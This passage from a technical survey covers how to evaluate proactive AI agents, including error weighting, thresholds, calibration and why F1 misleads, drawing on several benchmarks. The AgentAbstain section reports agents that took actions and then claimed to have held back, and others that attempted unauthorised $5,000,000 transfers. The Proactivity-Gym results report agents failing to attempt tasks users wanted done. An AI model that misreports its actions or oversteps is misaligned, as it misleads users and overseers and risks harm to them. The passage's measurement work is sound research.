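at least one success in k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

success in all k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Three successes in four runs give 1 and 3/6, or 0.5, for k = 2. The tester then averages over scenarios. Averaging the success rates first and raising the result to the power k would repeat the error of treating all scenarios as equally hard.

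### A needless reminder and a needless deletion

Most of the scores so far count a needless reminder and a needless deletion alike, as one false positive each. Suppose agent A sends ten needless reminders, while agent B sends two and deletes an appointment that the user meant to keep. A has 10 false positives and B has 3. A tester can give each kind of error a weight and add up

cost = Σ (number of errors of a kind × weight of that kind)

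If a reminder has a weight of 1 and a deletion a weight of w, A's total penalty is 10 and B's is 2 + w, so B is the worse agent if w is more than 8. Because the ranking depends on the value of w, which somebody has to choose, the raw counts should appear beside the total.

The weights can be based on how hard an action is to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for deciding what an agent may do alone. A tester could use the same classes to sort the agent's errors.

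| Class | Can someone undo the action? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Yes, fully, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A known further step makes up for it at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Only with human or outside help, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | No | Never act alone |

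A tool's name isn't enough to determine the class. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Undoing an action can also cause harm. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight tests. A final-state check that only compared the file with its original version would have recorded a perfect recovery.

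People may also disagree about the classes. Sufi reviewed the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed labels matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were more serious for 67 of the other 73. Weights built on such labels should be treated as provisional.

*POLAR* (2026) screens tool calls before they run and scores how reversible each one is. A call that another call can reverse exactly keeps its full starting weight. If a later call can only compensate for its effects, the weight is multiplied by one minus the expected loss, so a starting weight of 1 and a loss of 0.3 give 0.7. Irreversible calls and those with outside side effects get 0. The system also keeps a running total of losses and has a hard gate that can block a sequence of calls.

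Reversibility doesn't measure who bears the consequences. The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents, also covers whether the effect reaches other people or shared data and whether the action gives someone lasting access. A user can quickly stop sharing a folder with the wrong person, but that person may already have read it. Testers should therefore report a separate count of errors with outside effects, such as sent messages, payments and changes of access.

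For the worst errors, such as an unauthorised payment, a hard limit that fails the episode whatever else the agent did is safer than a large weight, because enough good reminders can offset the error in a weighted total. Even if an agent makes no unauthorised payment in 64 independent episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without one.

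### Knowing when to hold back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents stop when they shouldn't carry out a task. It has 263 pairs of tasks, each pair identical except for one detail that makes the second task wrong to carry out, such as a missing parameter or two conflicting records. Because every task starts from an instruction, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent should have started at all. For tasks that change something, the agent must pass two checks. One looks for the critical action in the log, and in the other an LLM judges whether the agent's final message declines or asks for clarification.

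An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so acting at random can't score above 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and abstained in 65.4% of those where it shouldn't have, while Claude's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%.

The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. On average, they abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for information. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent went ahead after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

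In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the critical action or delivered the requested information and then claimed to have held back. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A judge reading only the final message would have passed these runs. Three models also tried to transfer $5,000,000, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them. A check of the final state would have missed these attempts because no money moved, so a severity score should count attempts as well as completed actions.

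### What simulated users can't show

Simulated users make it practical to repeat an episode hundreds of times, but they only follow their instructions and profiles. Nathani and colleagues note that their simulated users don't get tired, juggle other tasks or differ in how much they trust an assistant. Changing the model that played the user didn't change how the assistants ranked. This supports comparisons between assistants, but it doesn't show that a real person would accept 78% of Claude's proposals.

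These users' environments are also simpler than real ones. In *ProEvent*, all negotiation about an event happens in one chat, whereas real plans often spread over several. The artificial style of the messages seems to matter less. When the researchers rewrote 50 cases by hand, the output changed in 6, compared with 8 when they just repeated the run. PARE-Bench has no banking app and no tasks lasting several days, so its success rates don't cover mistakes that lose money or errors that surface a week later.

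A simulation also cannot establish how much a mistake harms a particular person. A wrongly deleted appointment might be a coffee the user would happily have skipped or a medical visit with a three-month waiting list, and the log entry is the same for both. Measuring the harm requires a trial in which people live with the agent for weeks, a comparison group does without it, and researchers record both the tasks the agent completed and what people had to do to fix its mistakes. Such a trial could also show whether people stop trusting the agent, which a simulated user does only if someone has programmed it to.

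## Trading false alarms against missed opportunities

At each decision point, many agents score how likely the user is to need help and act if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed opportunities. Most benchmarks test an agent at a single threshold, so a poor result can mean either that the agent can't recognise when the user needs help or only that its threshold is too high or too low.

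### One agent at several thresholds

Suppose the agent in the earlier 200-point log acts at scores of 0.5 or more. The table shows what the same agent might do at other thresholds.

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | False alarms / points without a need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 83.3% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 60 | 4 | 37.5% | 90% | 37.5% |
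| 0 (always acts) | 40 | 160 | 0 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the last column of the table. These two rates are equal for an agent that guesses at random. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the agent gives a higher score to a randomly chosen point with a need than to a randomly chosen point without one. The area is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect agent and about 0.87 for this agent, if straight lines join the points on its curve.

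Changing the threshold moves an agent along its curve and changes only its willingness to act. An agent that is better at telling need from no need has a higher curve. Signal detection theory measures that ability as

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarms / points without a need)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The formula assumes that the scores for points with and without a need form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres.

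On ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues' benchmark of recorded computer use, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini are closer in d′ than in accuracy. The published scores imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 met 81% of needs and raised false alarms at 52% of the other moments, while GPT-4o-mini met 96% and raised false alarms at 86%. Their accuracies are 64.4% and 54.9%, and their d′ values are 0.82 and 0.68. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the best threshold for each model would give accuracies of about 66% and 63%, so most of the accuracy gap would come from GPT-4o-mini's lower threshold for acting.

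An agent that answers only yes or no can still have an adjustable threshold. Andrist and colleagues' assistant decides every second whether a step is complete. They compared moving on at the first "yes" with waiting for two or three in a row. Waiting for more than one "yes" can keep the assistant from moving on too early, but waiting for three also delays every correct move by at least two seconds.

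### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a missed opportunity and p the probability that the user needs help. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good when

(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

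p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FN)

If a false alarm and a missed opportunity are equally bad, the agent should act when there is at least a 50% chance that stepping in is right. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 25%, and in the reverse case it rises to 75%.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived such a threshold for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It assigned a value to each of the four combinations of acting or not acting when the user does or doesn't need help. C_FA is then the value lost by acting when the user doesn't need help, and C_FN is the value lost by not acting when they do.

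These are the total costs on the 200-point log:

| Threshold | F1 | Both errors cost 1 | Miss costs 3, false alarm 1 | False alarm costs 3, miss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 24 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 52.9% | 64 | 72 | 184 |
| Never acts | 0% | 40 | 120 | 40 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.5, which also gives the lowest total penalty if a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts three times as much as a miss, a threshold of 0.8 gives the lowest penalty, and 0.5 is worse than never acting. The precision an agent needs to do better than never acting depends on how the two errors are weighted. In this second case it must be above 75%, and the agent's precision at 0.5 is only 60%.

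However, overall precision is a poor guide to whether to lower the threshold. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 26 interventions, of which 10 (38%) are right. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, these extra interventions aren't worth making, even though overall precision stays above 50%. They are worthwhile only if a miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

### When needs are rare

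Precision also depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of no-need points with a false alarm, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps recall at 75% and f at 12.5%, as in the log with a threshold of 0.5.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 2% | 11% |

At a base rate of 2%, 2,000 decision points contain 40 needs. The agent meets 30 of them and raises 245 false alarms. To get back to 60% precision, it would have to cut its false alarms from 12.5% to about 1% of the points without a need. Even 1% may be too high for an agent that decides every second, because that allows about 36 false alarms an hour.

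When only the base rate falls, the ROC curve stays the same but the precision-recall curve drops. An agent can therefore have a good ROC curve and still send its user mostly false alarms.

A benchmark in which half the samples are needs, such as the balanced voice-agent test described earlier, is useful for comparing how well agents recognise needs, but its precision figures and any threshold tuned on it don't apply to ordinary life. DeepSeek-V3.2's precision is 61% on ProAgentBench's timing test, where roughly 50% of samples are needs. At the 25.3% base rate of ProAgentBench's recordings, it would fall to about 34%. That estimate may be too low, because the timing test leaves out easy no-need moments. Publishing recall and f separately lets readers work out precision for their own base rate.

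Training on balanced data causes the same problem. LookOut's classifier started with about 500 messages relevant to scheduling and 500 irrelevant ones. Suppose it gives a message an 80% chance of being relevant, or odds of 4 to 1, and that estimate is right for the balanced set. In an inbox where 1 message in 20 is relevant, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%, so a program that steps in only above 50% should stay silent.

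### PRISM's two probabilities

Someone who needs help may still reject a particular offer. PRISM, the agent that Fu and colleagues built, therefore estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help (p_need) and that they would accept the offer (p_accept). It treats every rejected offer as a false alarm, so speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. Silence has an expected cost of p_accept × p_need × C_FN, because it does harm only if the user needs help and would have accepted it. The agent speaks when the cost of speaking is no higher, which gives

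p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the user is 90% likely to need help, the agent should speak when the user is at least 36% likely to accept the help (1/2.8). That threshold rises to 71% (1/1.4) if the user is only 20% likely to need help.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that need and acceptance are independent, which they rarely are. If a user has a 40% chance of needing help and would accept an offer if and only if they needed it, acceptance is also 40% likely. Speaking has an expected loss of 0.6 and silence 0.8, so the agent should speak. PRISM's rule keeps the agent silent because it counts the uncertainty about need twice and so requires a 56% chance of acceptance.

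When Fu and colleagues raised the ratio of the penalty for false alarms (C_FA) to the penalty for missed opportunities (C_FN) from 1:4 to 1.2:1, recall fell from 100% to 89.6% and precision rose from 70.4% to 76.8%. A designer can therefore make the agent more cautious by raising this ratio, without retraining the agent.

PRISM also reconsiders borderline cases, where the estimated acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, using a slower reasoning pass. This raised F1 from 83.09% to 88.15% and 95th-percentile latency from 176 to 196 milliseconds. An appendix table gives an F1 of only 84.44% for what appears to be the same setting, so the gain may be closer to one point than five.

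The gate hardly ever kept the agent silent in the main experiment. The published precision, recall, accuracy and F1 all match 178 accepted offers, 53 rejected offers, 2 wrong silences and no correct silences, so PRISM spoke at 231 of 233 events. The figures from human judges imply 227 offers at 229 events. Fu and colleagues credit the gate with part of the improvement, but it silenced the agent too rarely to have prevented many false alarms. The higher precision must come mostly from better offers or from the change of judge discussed earlier.

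### Calibration

Rules that weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed opportunity work only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The scores in the 200-point log are not calibrated. Only 38% of the points scored between 0.5 and 0.8 are needs, so an agent that treated its scores as probabilities would act too often.

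The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed share of needs in each bin, weighted by the number of cases. A low ECE doesn't mean that an agent can recognise needs. On the log, predicting the base rate of 20% at every point would give an ECE of zero without distinguishing the points where there is a need from those where there isn't.

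Fu and colleagues tested three thresholds on Qwen3-8B before training or calibrating it:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 71.96% | 92.42% | 80.74% |
| Set by the costs alone | 59.67% | 38.54% | 46.83% |
| Set by the costs and p_need | 68.29% | 72.41% | 70.29% |

The fixed threshold beat the adaptive one on both precision and recall, so the adaptive rule was worse, not just more cautious. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated estimates of need. A higher threshold normally raises precision and lowers recall, but in the middle row both fell. This suggests that the model's most confident offers weren't its best ones, a ranking problem that calibration alone can't fix.

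After training the model, they calibrated it with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant. The constant for need was 0.5, which raises a predicted 70% to 84%, so the trained model had been underconfident. ECE fell from 21.53% to 12.16% for need and from 13.19% to 7.42% for acceptance. F1 rose by 0.85 points in one table and 1.49 in another.

The acceptance estimates remained weak. Their Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) improved only from 18.58% to 18.20%. Users accepted about 75% of the offers, and predicting 75% for every one would give a Brier score of about 18.8%.

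The paper states that adaptive thresholds beat fixed ones after calibration. The closest test of this claim sets p_need to 1, which makes the threshold constant, and F1 drops from 86.61% to 63.19%. But this change can only lower the threshold, and the full agent already spoke at all but two events, so the change could add at most two offers. Two extra offers can't cut precision from 77% to 46%, so something else must have differed between the runs. A fair comparison would sweep both kinds of threshold on the same calibrated model and plot the two curves.

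### An area for benefit and burden

Fu and colleagues also summarise the trade-off in one number, AUDBC. They vary the penalty for a miss, plot the agent's net benefit against its burden on the user, and take the area under the curve. In the main text, burden is the share of offers that users reject, and net benefit is the improvement over always staying silent, minus penalties for errors.

The appendix uses different definitions. Burden is the share of events at which the agent speaks. Benefit is the sum of the agent's own acceptance estimates for those events, divided by the total number of events. An agent that speaks at half the events and estimates an 80% chance of acceptance each time has a burden of 0.5 and a benefit of 0.4. If it became overconfident and estimated 100%, its benefit would rise to 0.5 even though no user would be better off.

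By this definition, benefit can never exceed burden, so the area can't exceed 50%. The paper reports areas of up to 88.52%, which must involve scaling that the formula leaves out. The appendix also uses one minus the correct threshold, so its agent would require more certainty of acceptance when the need is greater. These areas are therefore a weak basis for comparing agents. A sounder version would measure benefit by what users actually accepted and include the curve along with the area.

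### Where the costs come from

The cost rule needs a price for an interruption, and researchers have tried to measure one since long before LLMs. In 2003, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, had people watch videos of themselves at work and label how costly an interruption would have been at each moment. The participants could also state how many dollars they would pay to avoid a phone call or an on-screen alert in each state. The expected cost of an interruption is then

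Σ (probability of each state × cost of the interruption in that state)

Suppose a user would pay $1 to avoid an alert when busy and nothing when free. If there is a 70% chance that the user is busy, the alert has an expected cost of 70 cents, so it should appear only if it is worth more than 70 cents to the user.

Horvitz's work on LookOut shows why a fixed penalty for each kind of mistake is too simple. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Users could set the thresholds themselves, or the values assigned to each outcome.

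In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible had software ask four Microsoft employees at intervals over several weeks whether they were busy. A model then predicted their answers from computer activity, calendars, location and nearby conversation. It was right on 70% to 87% of held-out cases, depending on the person. Some of this accuracy may come from how the researchers labeled unanswered prompts. They counted these as "busy" if the person was using the computer or talking, both of which were also inputs to the model.

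A more objective measure is resumption lag, the time people take to get back to their work after an interruption. Iqbal and Bailey (2006) measured it in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* by interrupting people at various boundaries within a task. Resumption lag captures lost time but not annoyance or lost trust.

For coding assistants, the field study of 15 programmers described earlier gives a rough idea of how much timing matters. The programmers engaged with 52% of suggestions made after a commit, but at most 38% of those made after they had rejected an AI edit. If engagement means the help was wanted, a suggestion after a commit is worth making when a miss is at least 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm. After a rejected edit, a miss would have to be at least 1.6 times as bad.

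False alarms can also make later help less effective. Tang and colleagues link low precision to alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore or switch off alerts. They cite earlier work for this link and don't measure it in their own participants.

In the study described earlier, Oh and colleagues asked participants, mostly students and all familiar with LLMs, to rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 at three points in each simulated week. The agent's work was always correct, but it sometimes acted without the approval the user had asked for, or asked for approval the user had waived. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when such a mistake followed good behaviour, and rose by an average of 1.27 points when good behaviour followed a mistake. When a mistake came between two good actions, trust ended at 3.43, a full point below where it began, although participants rated the last action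 4.71 for appropriateness.

Participants objected more to an agent that acted without required approval than to one that asked needlessly. In some comparisons, they chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval, and one that respected those wishes but left out a detail. They chose the agent that respected the user's wishes 68.3% of the time when the user had asked it to get approval first, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told it to go ahead. When told to go ahead, the other agent asked a needless question, which participants mostly accepted in return for complete work.

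Whether participants would accept help also depended on when the agent did the work. They would accept correct help that competed with their current task in only 26.7% of cases, but help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even if they had to correct it in the morning. Because participants were judging imagined situations, these results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

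### The case for silence and the case for help

Several of these findings suggest that agents should lean towards staying silent. Most event streams contain few moments when the user needs help, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many interruptions. A user who gets no help can often still ask for it, but one who is interrupted has already lost attention to the interruption. Users also seem to lose trust faster than they regain it.

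Andrist and colleagues suggest that an assistant should be conservative by default and step in only when several signals agree, for example when the step looks complete, the user isn't speaking and a plausible amount of time has passed. Suppose two signals each have 75% recall and raise false alarms at 12.5% of the points where no help is needed, and their errors are independent. Requiring both signals to agree lowers recall to 56% and the false alarm rate to 1.6%. If help is needed at 2% of all points, precision rises from 11% to 42%. The gain is smaller if both signals tend to be wrong at the same moments.

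Missed opportunities are easy to overlook because a user can complain about a needless message but may never learn about a warning that didn't come. A cautious agent also gets fewer reactions to learn from. Some misses are so harmful that even a small chance of need justifies speaking. If missing a fire is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should speak once the chance of fire exceeds about 1%. Fu and colleagues want hard rules to ensure that a gate weighing misses against false alarms doesn't suppress critical security warnings. They also note that misses do more harm as a deadline approaches, while false alarms do less harm when the user is visibly stuck.

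Agents can also hold back too much after recognising a need. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with ten scenarios of seven to ten days each. Every scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how far they want the agent to go. They tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. When the user wanted the agent to carry out a task, the agents ended without a valid attempt in 77.21% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 did so in 45.96%.

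The agents also struggled to defer tasks. In each scenario, two tasks compete for limited time or resources, and the agent has to deal with the urgent one and explicitly defer the other. On average, agents chose the urgent task in 44.32% of runs but deferred the other in only 10.8%. Claude Opus 5 got both decisions right in 51.7% of runs, and every other model averaged below 20%. Not mentioning the second task doesn't count as deferring it, so a low score doesn't always mean the agent prioritized the wrong task.

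An agent can often choose an option between acting and staying silent, such as asking the user. Horvitz had LookOut ask when it was unsure, which creates one threshold between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. Suppose a false alarm and a miss each carry a penalty of 1, and a question carries a penalty of 0.2 whether or not the user needs help. Silence is best when the probability that the user needs help is below 20%, a question is best between 20% and 80%, and action is best above 80%. If the penalty for a question is 0.5 or more, asking is never better than both acting and staying silent.

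Another option is to wait. Horvitz (2005) describes experiments with bounded deferral, in which the system holds an alert while the user is busy, but only up to a preset maximum delay. This suits a message that can wait ten minutes, but the maximum has to be shorter than the time left before the message stops being useful.

### Limits on interruptions per hour

A designer can also cap the number of interruptions. BusyBody let users choose how many training prompts they would tolerate per hour and pause the prompts for an hour or a day. A cap is easy for users to understand and protects them from a badly calibrated agent, but it doesn't ensure that the interruptions it allows are useful.

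Suppose the 200-point log covers ten hours, and the agent with a threshold of 0.5 wants to intervene five times in each. A cap of three an hour leaves 30 of its 50 interventions. If the agent simply makes the first three each hour and they are no better than the rest, 18 of the 30 will be right. If it could pick the 30 with the highest scores over the whole day, about 22 would be right. A live agent can't see the whole day in advance, but it can become more selective as its allowance runs down. If using up one interruption has a value of λ, because a better occasion may come later, the cost rule becomes

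p ≥ (C_FA + λ) / (C_FA + C_FN)

With C_FA = 1, C_FN = 3 and λ = 1, the threshold rises from 25% to 50%.

A fixed hourly cap works badly when needs come in bursts, as the requests for help in ProAgentBench did. It goes partly unused in quiet hours and blocks useful help in busy ones. A daily allowance with a looser hourly limit would handle bursts better, and urgent warnings should be exempt. Testers should keep separate counts of the needs that the agent recognised but the cap blocked and the needs that it failed to notice, because raising the cap can help only with the blocked ones.

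## Why F1 and other single scores mislead

Most papers on proactive agents score the decision to step in with one number, usually F1. Its formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), has no term for correct silences and gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss. It also doesn't measure when an intervention came or how much harm it did.

A good agent correctly stays silent most of the time, but F1 does not count correct silences. In the ProactiveBench run described earlier, the Pro-Memory system of Bei and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly stayed silent on 55 events. Its F1 was 73.8%, and would have been the same if the test had left out those events.

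Two agents with the same F1 can also make very different mistakes. Agent A, from the 200-point log, meets 30 of the log's 40 needs and raises 20 false alarms. Agent B meets 24 and raises 8. Both have an F1 of 66.7%. B makes 24 errors and A makes 30, so B is better if all errors are equally bad, but A is better if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

A high F1 doesn't show that stepping in helped. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) makes this point about monitors that interrupt another AI agent when they expect it to fail. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks without a monitor, and the monitor rescues 30% of those failures but ruins 10% of the successes. The monitor adds 6 points to the success rate and takes away 8, so the rate drops from 80% to 78%. If r is the share of failures rescued and d the share of successes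 ruined, the monitor helps only if the agent's failure rate without it is above d / (r + d), here 25%. The paper recommends measuring r and d in a pilot of perhaps 50 to 100 tasks. That would give only a rough estimate of r, because even 100 tasks would include only about 20 failures, leaving a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

### The agent that always acts

An agent that intervenes at every decision point misses nothing, so its recall is 1. If p is the share of its interventions that are accepted, its precision is p and

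F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives 18% for p = 10%, 33% for p = 20% and 67% for p = 50%. On a benchmark with fixed labels, p is the base rate, and an agent's F1 must exceed the figure for that rate to show any ability to recognise needs.

An agent that acts at random gets a higher F1 the more often it acts. If the base rate is b and the agent acts at a random share q of the decision points, its F1 is about 2bq / (b + q). At a base rate of 20%, an agent that acts at a random fifth of the points scores 20%, while one that always acts scores 33%. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a system with no information maximises its expected F1 by always predicting "yes", whatever the base rate.

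They also found that if a system does have information and its probabilities are calibrated, it gets its highest F1 by acting whenever the probability is above half of the best F1 it can achieve. Under the cost rule from the previous section, this threshold implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error.

| Best achievable F1 | Threshold for acting | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
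|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 10% | 9 |

An agent that is worse at recognising needs has to interrupt more freely to maximise its F1. The maximum comes from stepping in when the probability that the user needs help passes a threshold, which is never above 50%. Tuning for F1 therefore never suits a user who minds a false alarm more than a miss.

The threshold for one event also depends on all the others in the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the system should say "yes" to a case with a 10% probability if it is the most likely case in its batch. If all the others have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to two thirds, and the system should say "yes" only above about 33%, which rules out the 10% case. A proactive agent that followed this rule would interrupt on one day and stay silent on another, even if the user was just as likely to need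 help and the interruption was just as burdensome.

Averaging F1 over categories can make this worse. When a system can't recognise a rare category, it gets the highest average by predicting that category for every item. Lipton and colleagues showed this with the 26,853 subject labels used for medical articles. A benchmark that averaged F1 over types of need could likewise favour an agent that raised a rare kind of alert at every opportunity.

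### The 2024 results on ProactiveBench

The models that Lu and colleagues tested in 2024 are old, but later papers still compare their results with these scores. The last column gives 2p / (1 + p), the F1 of an agent that always acts and has the same precision, p, as the tested model.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Always acts, same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 100% | 49.78% | 50.66% | 66.47% | 66.47% |
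| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Proactive | 99.06% | 49.76% | 52.86% | 66.25% | 66.45% |
| GPT-4o | 98.11% | 48.15% | 49.78% | 64.60% | 65.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.89% | 45.37% | 49.78% | 62.00% | 62.42% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.02% | 44.00% | 43.61% | 60.74% | 61.11% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.86% | 38.16% | 39.06% | 55.06% | 55.24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.28% | 36.12% | 52.15% | 52.16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.47% | 37.31% | 52.42% | 31.65% | 54.34% |

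For seven of the eight models, F1 is within half a point of the last column, so it adds almost no information beyond precision. The best model's figures imply 111 accepted offers, 112 rejected offers, 4 correct silences and no misses. The same pattern appears in 2026 with PRISM, the agent that Fu and colleagues trained. Its F1 is 86.61%, while an agent that always intervened with the same precision would score 87.04%.

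Claude 3 Sonnet is the exception, with higher accuracy than Qwen2-7B-Proactive but less than half the F1. Its figures imply 25 accepted offers, 42 rejected offers, 66 misses and 94 correct silences. It made 108 errors and Qwen2-7B-Proactive made 112, so the two are nearly level if all errors are equally bad. Their F1 scores differ because of how often each model offered help.

Lu and colleagues don't report a score for an agent that never speaks, but later runs by Bei and colleagues let us estimate it. In those runs, the reward model accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5's silence on 148 of the same 233 events. If this is the 2024 reward model, and whether it accepts a silence depends only on the events, an agent that never spoke would be right on at least 148 of them. Its accuracy would be at least 63.5%, well above that of every model in the table, but its F1 would be zero.

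Letting models offer up to three tasks at once raised F1 more than fine-tuning did. GPT-4o rose from 64.60% to 77.72%, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 52.15% to 78.80%, overtaking GPT-4o. Fine-tuning added 11 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 6 for Qwen2-7B. The test counted a set of offers as accepted if the user would accept any one of them, and as a single false alarm if the user rejected them all. GPT-4o's accepted sets rose from 104 to 143, but the user may have had up to 675 suggestions to read instead of 216.

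In another experiment, GPT-4o could revise its draft after seeing the reward model's verdict. Accuracy rose from 49.78% to 57.61%, while F1 fell from 64.60% to 56.00%. The agent stepped in less often, with a recall of 56.76%. Because the same reward model gave the feedback and judged the results, neither figure measures unaided skill, but they show that F1 can fall when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

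F1 can also hide a difference that users would notice. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) applied a filter to the published outputs of the two fine-tuned agents, which silenced them at events the filter rated unlikely to need help. This would cut model calls by 25% for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Proactive and 21% for Qwen2-7B-Proactive. Because both agents speak at more than nine in ten events, their users would also get roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer offers. F1 rose by only 1.4 points for the LLaMA agent and 0.9 points for the Qwen2 agent.

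### Which gaps are larger than chance

The score of 66.47% rests on 227 scored events. For an agent that almost always acts, chance affects F1 mainly through precision. With 223 offers and a precision of 49.78%, the standard error of precision is

√(0.4978 × 0.5022 / 223) = 3.3 points

The slope of F1 = 2p / (1 + p) with respect to precision p is 2 / (1 + p)², or 0.89 at this precision, so the standard error of F1 is 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60.6% to 72.3%, about 6 points either side of the score. If two such scores are independent, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

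By that standard, the test can't distinguish the two fine-tuned models from each other (0.2 points apart) or from GPT-4o (up to 1.9 points away). Qwen2-7B's 5.7-point gain from fine-tuning is also within the margin. LLaMA-3.1-8B's 11.2-point gain and the best model's 14.3-point lead over GPT-4o-mini are outside it.

All the models saw the same events, so a paired comparison, event by event, would be more precise. But the best model had only 7 more accepted offers than GPT-4o, which would be statistically significant only if the verdicts on the two models differed for no more than about ten events.

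The true margins are probably wider, because the 233 events come from 12 scenarios, and events in the same scenario tend to be alike. Even a correlation of 0.05 between them would make the variance 1 + 18.4 × 0.05 = 1.9 times as large. The margin on one score would grow from 6 to 8 points, and the margin on the gap between two scores would grow to about 11.5 points, slightly more than LLaMA's gain from fine-tuning in the paper's table (55.06% to 66.25%). The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper's text gives different figures (44.78% to 61.74%), but the table's figures are consistent with its precision and recall.

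A benchmark would need about 3,900 independent events to detect a difference of 2 points between agents like these without pairing.

### ProActor's ranking index

Some papers combine several metrics to avoid the gaps in any single one. Ding and colleagues rank agents with a Proactiveness Ranking Index (PRI), built from six of ProActor's metrics. They first rescale each metric within the group of agents under comparison:

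rescaled value = (value − lowest in group) / (highest in group − lowest in group)

PRI is the harmonic mean of a consistency index and a timing index, so an agent can't make up for very poor timing with excellent consistency. If the consistency index is 1.0 and the timing index is 0.1, for example, PRI is only 0.18. The consistency index averages the rescaled action consistency, the consistency of the best action at each turn, and one minus the relative gap between those two values. The timing index averages proactive timing, ready action rate, and one minus the fault trigger rate.

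The rescaling makes each agent's score depend on the other agents in the table. On the customer-service dialogues, ProActor trained with the blended reward has a PRI of 0.684 in a table that compares it with other models and 0.603 in a table that compares training rewards, even though its underlying results are the same. On the mortgage dialogues, the version trained on the rubric alone has a PRI of 0.560 in one table and 0.422 in the other.

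The ranking of two agents can change even if both agents stay the same. Suppose agent D scores 0.40 for consistency and 0.25 for timing, and agent E scores 0.50 for consistency and 0.20 for timing. The table applies the same method to these two scores, with a third agent added to the group.

| Third agent's consistency and timing | D's index | E's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
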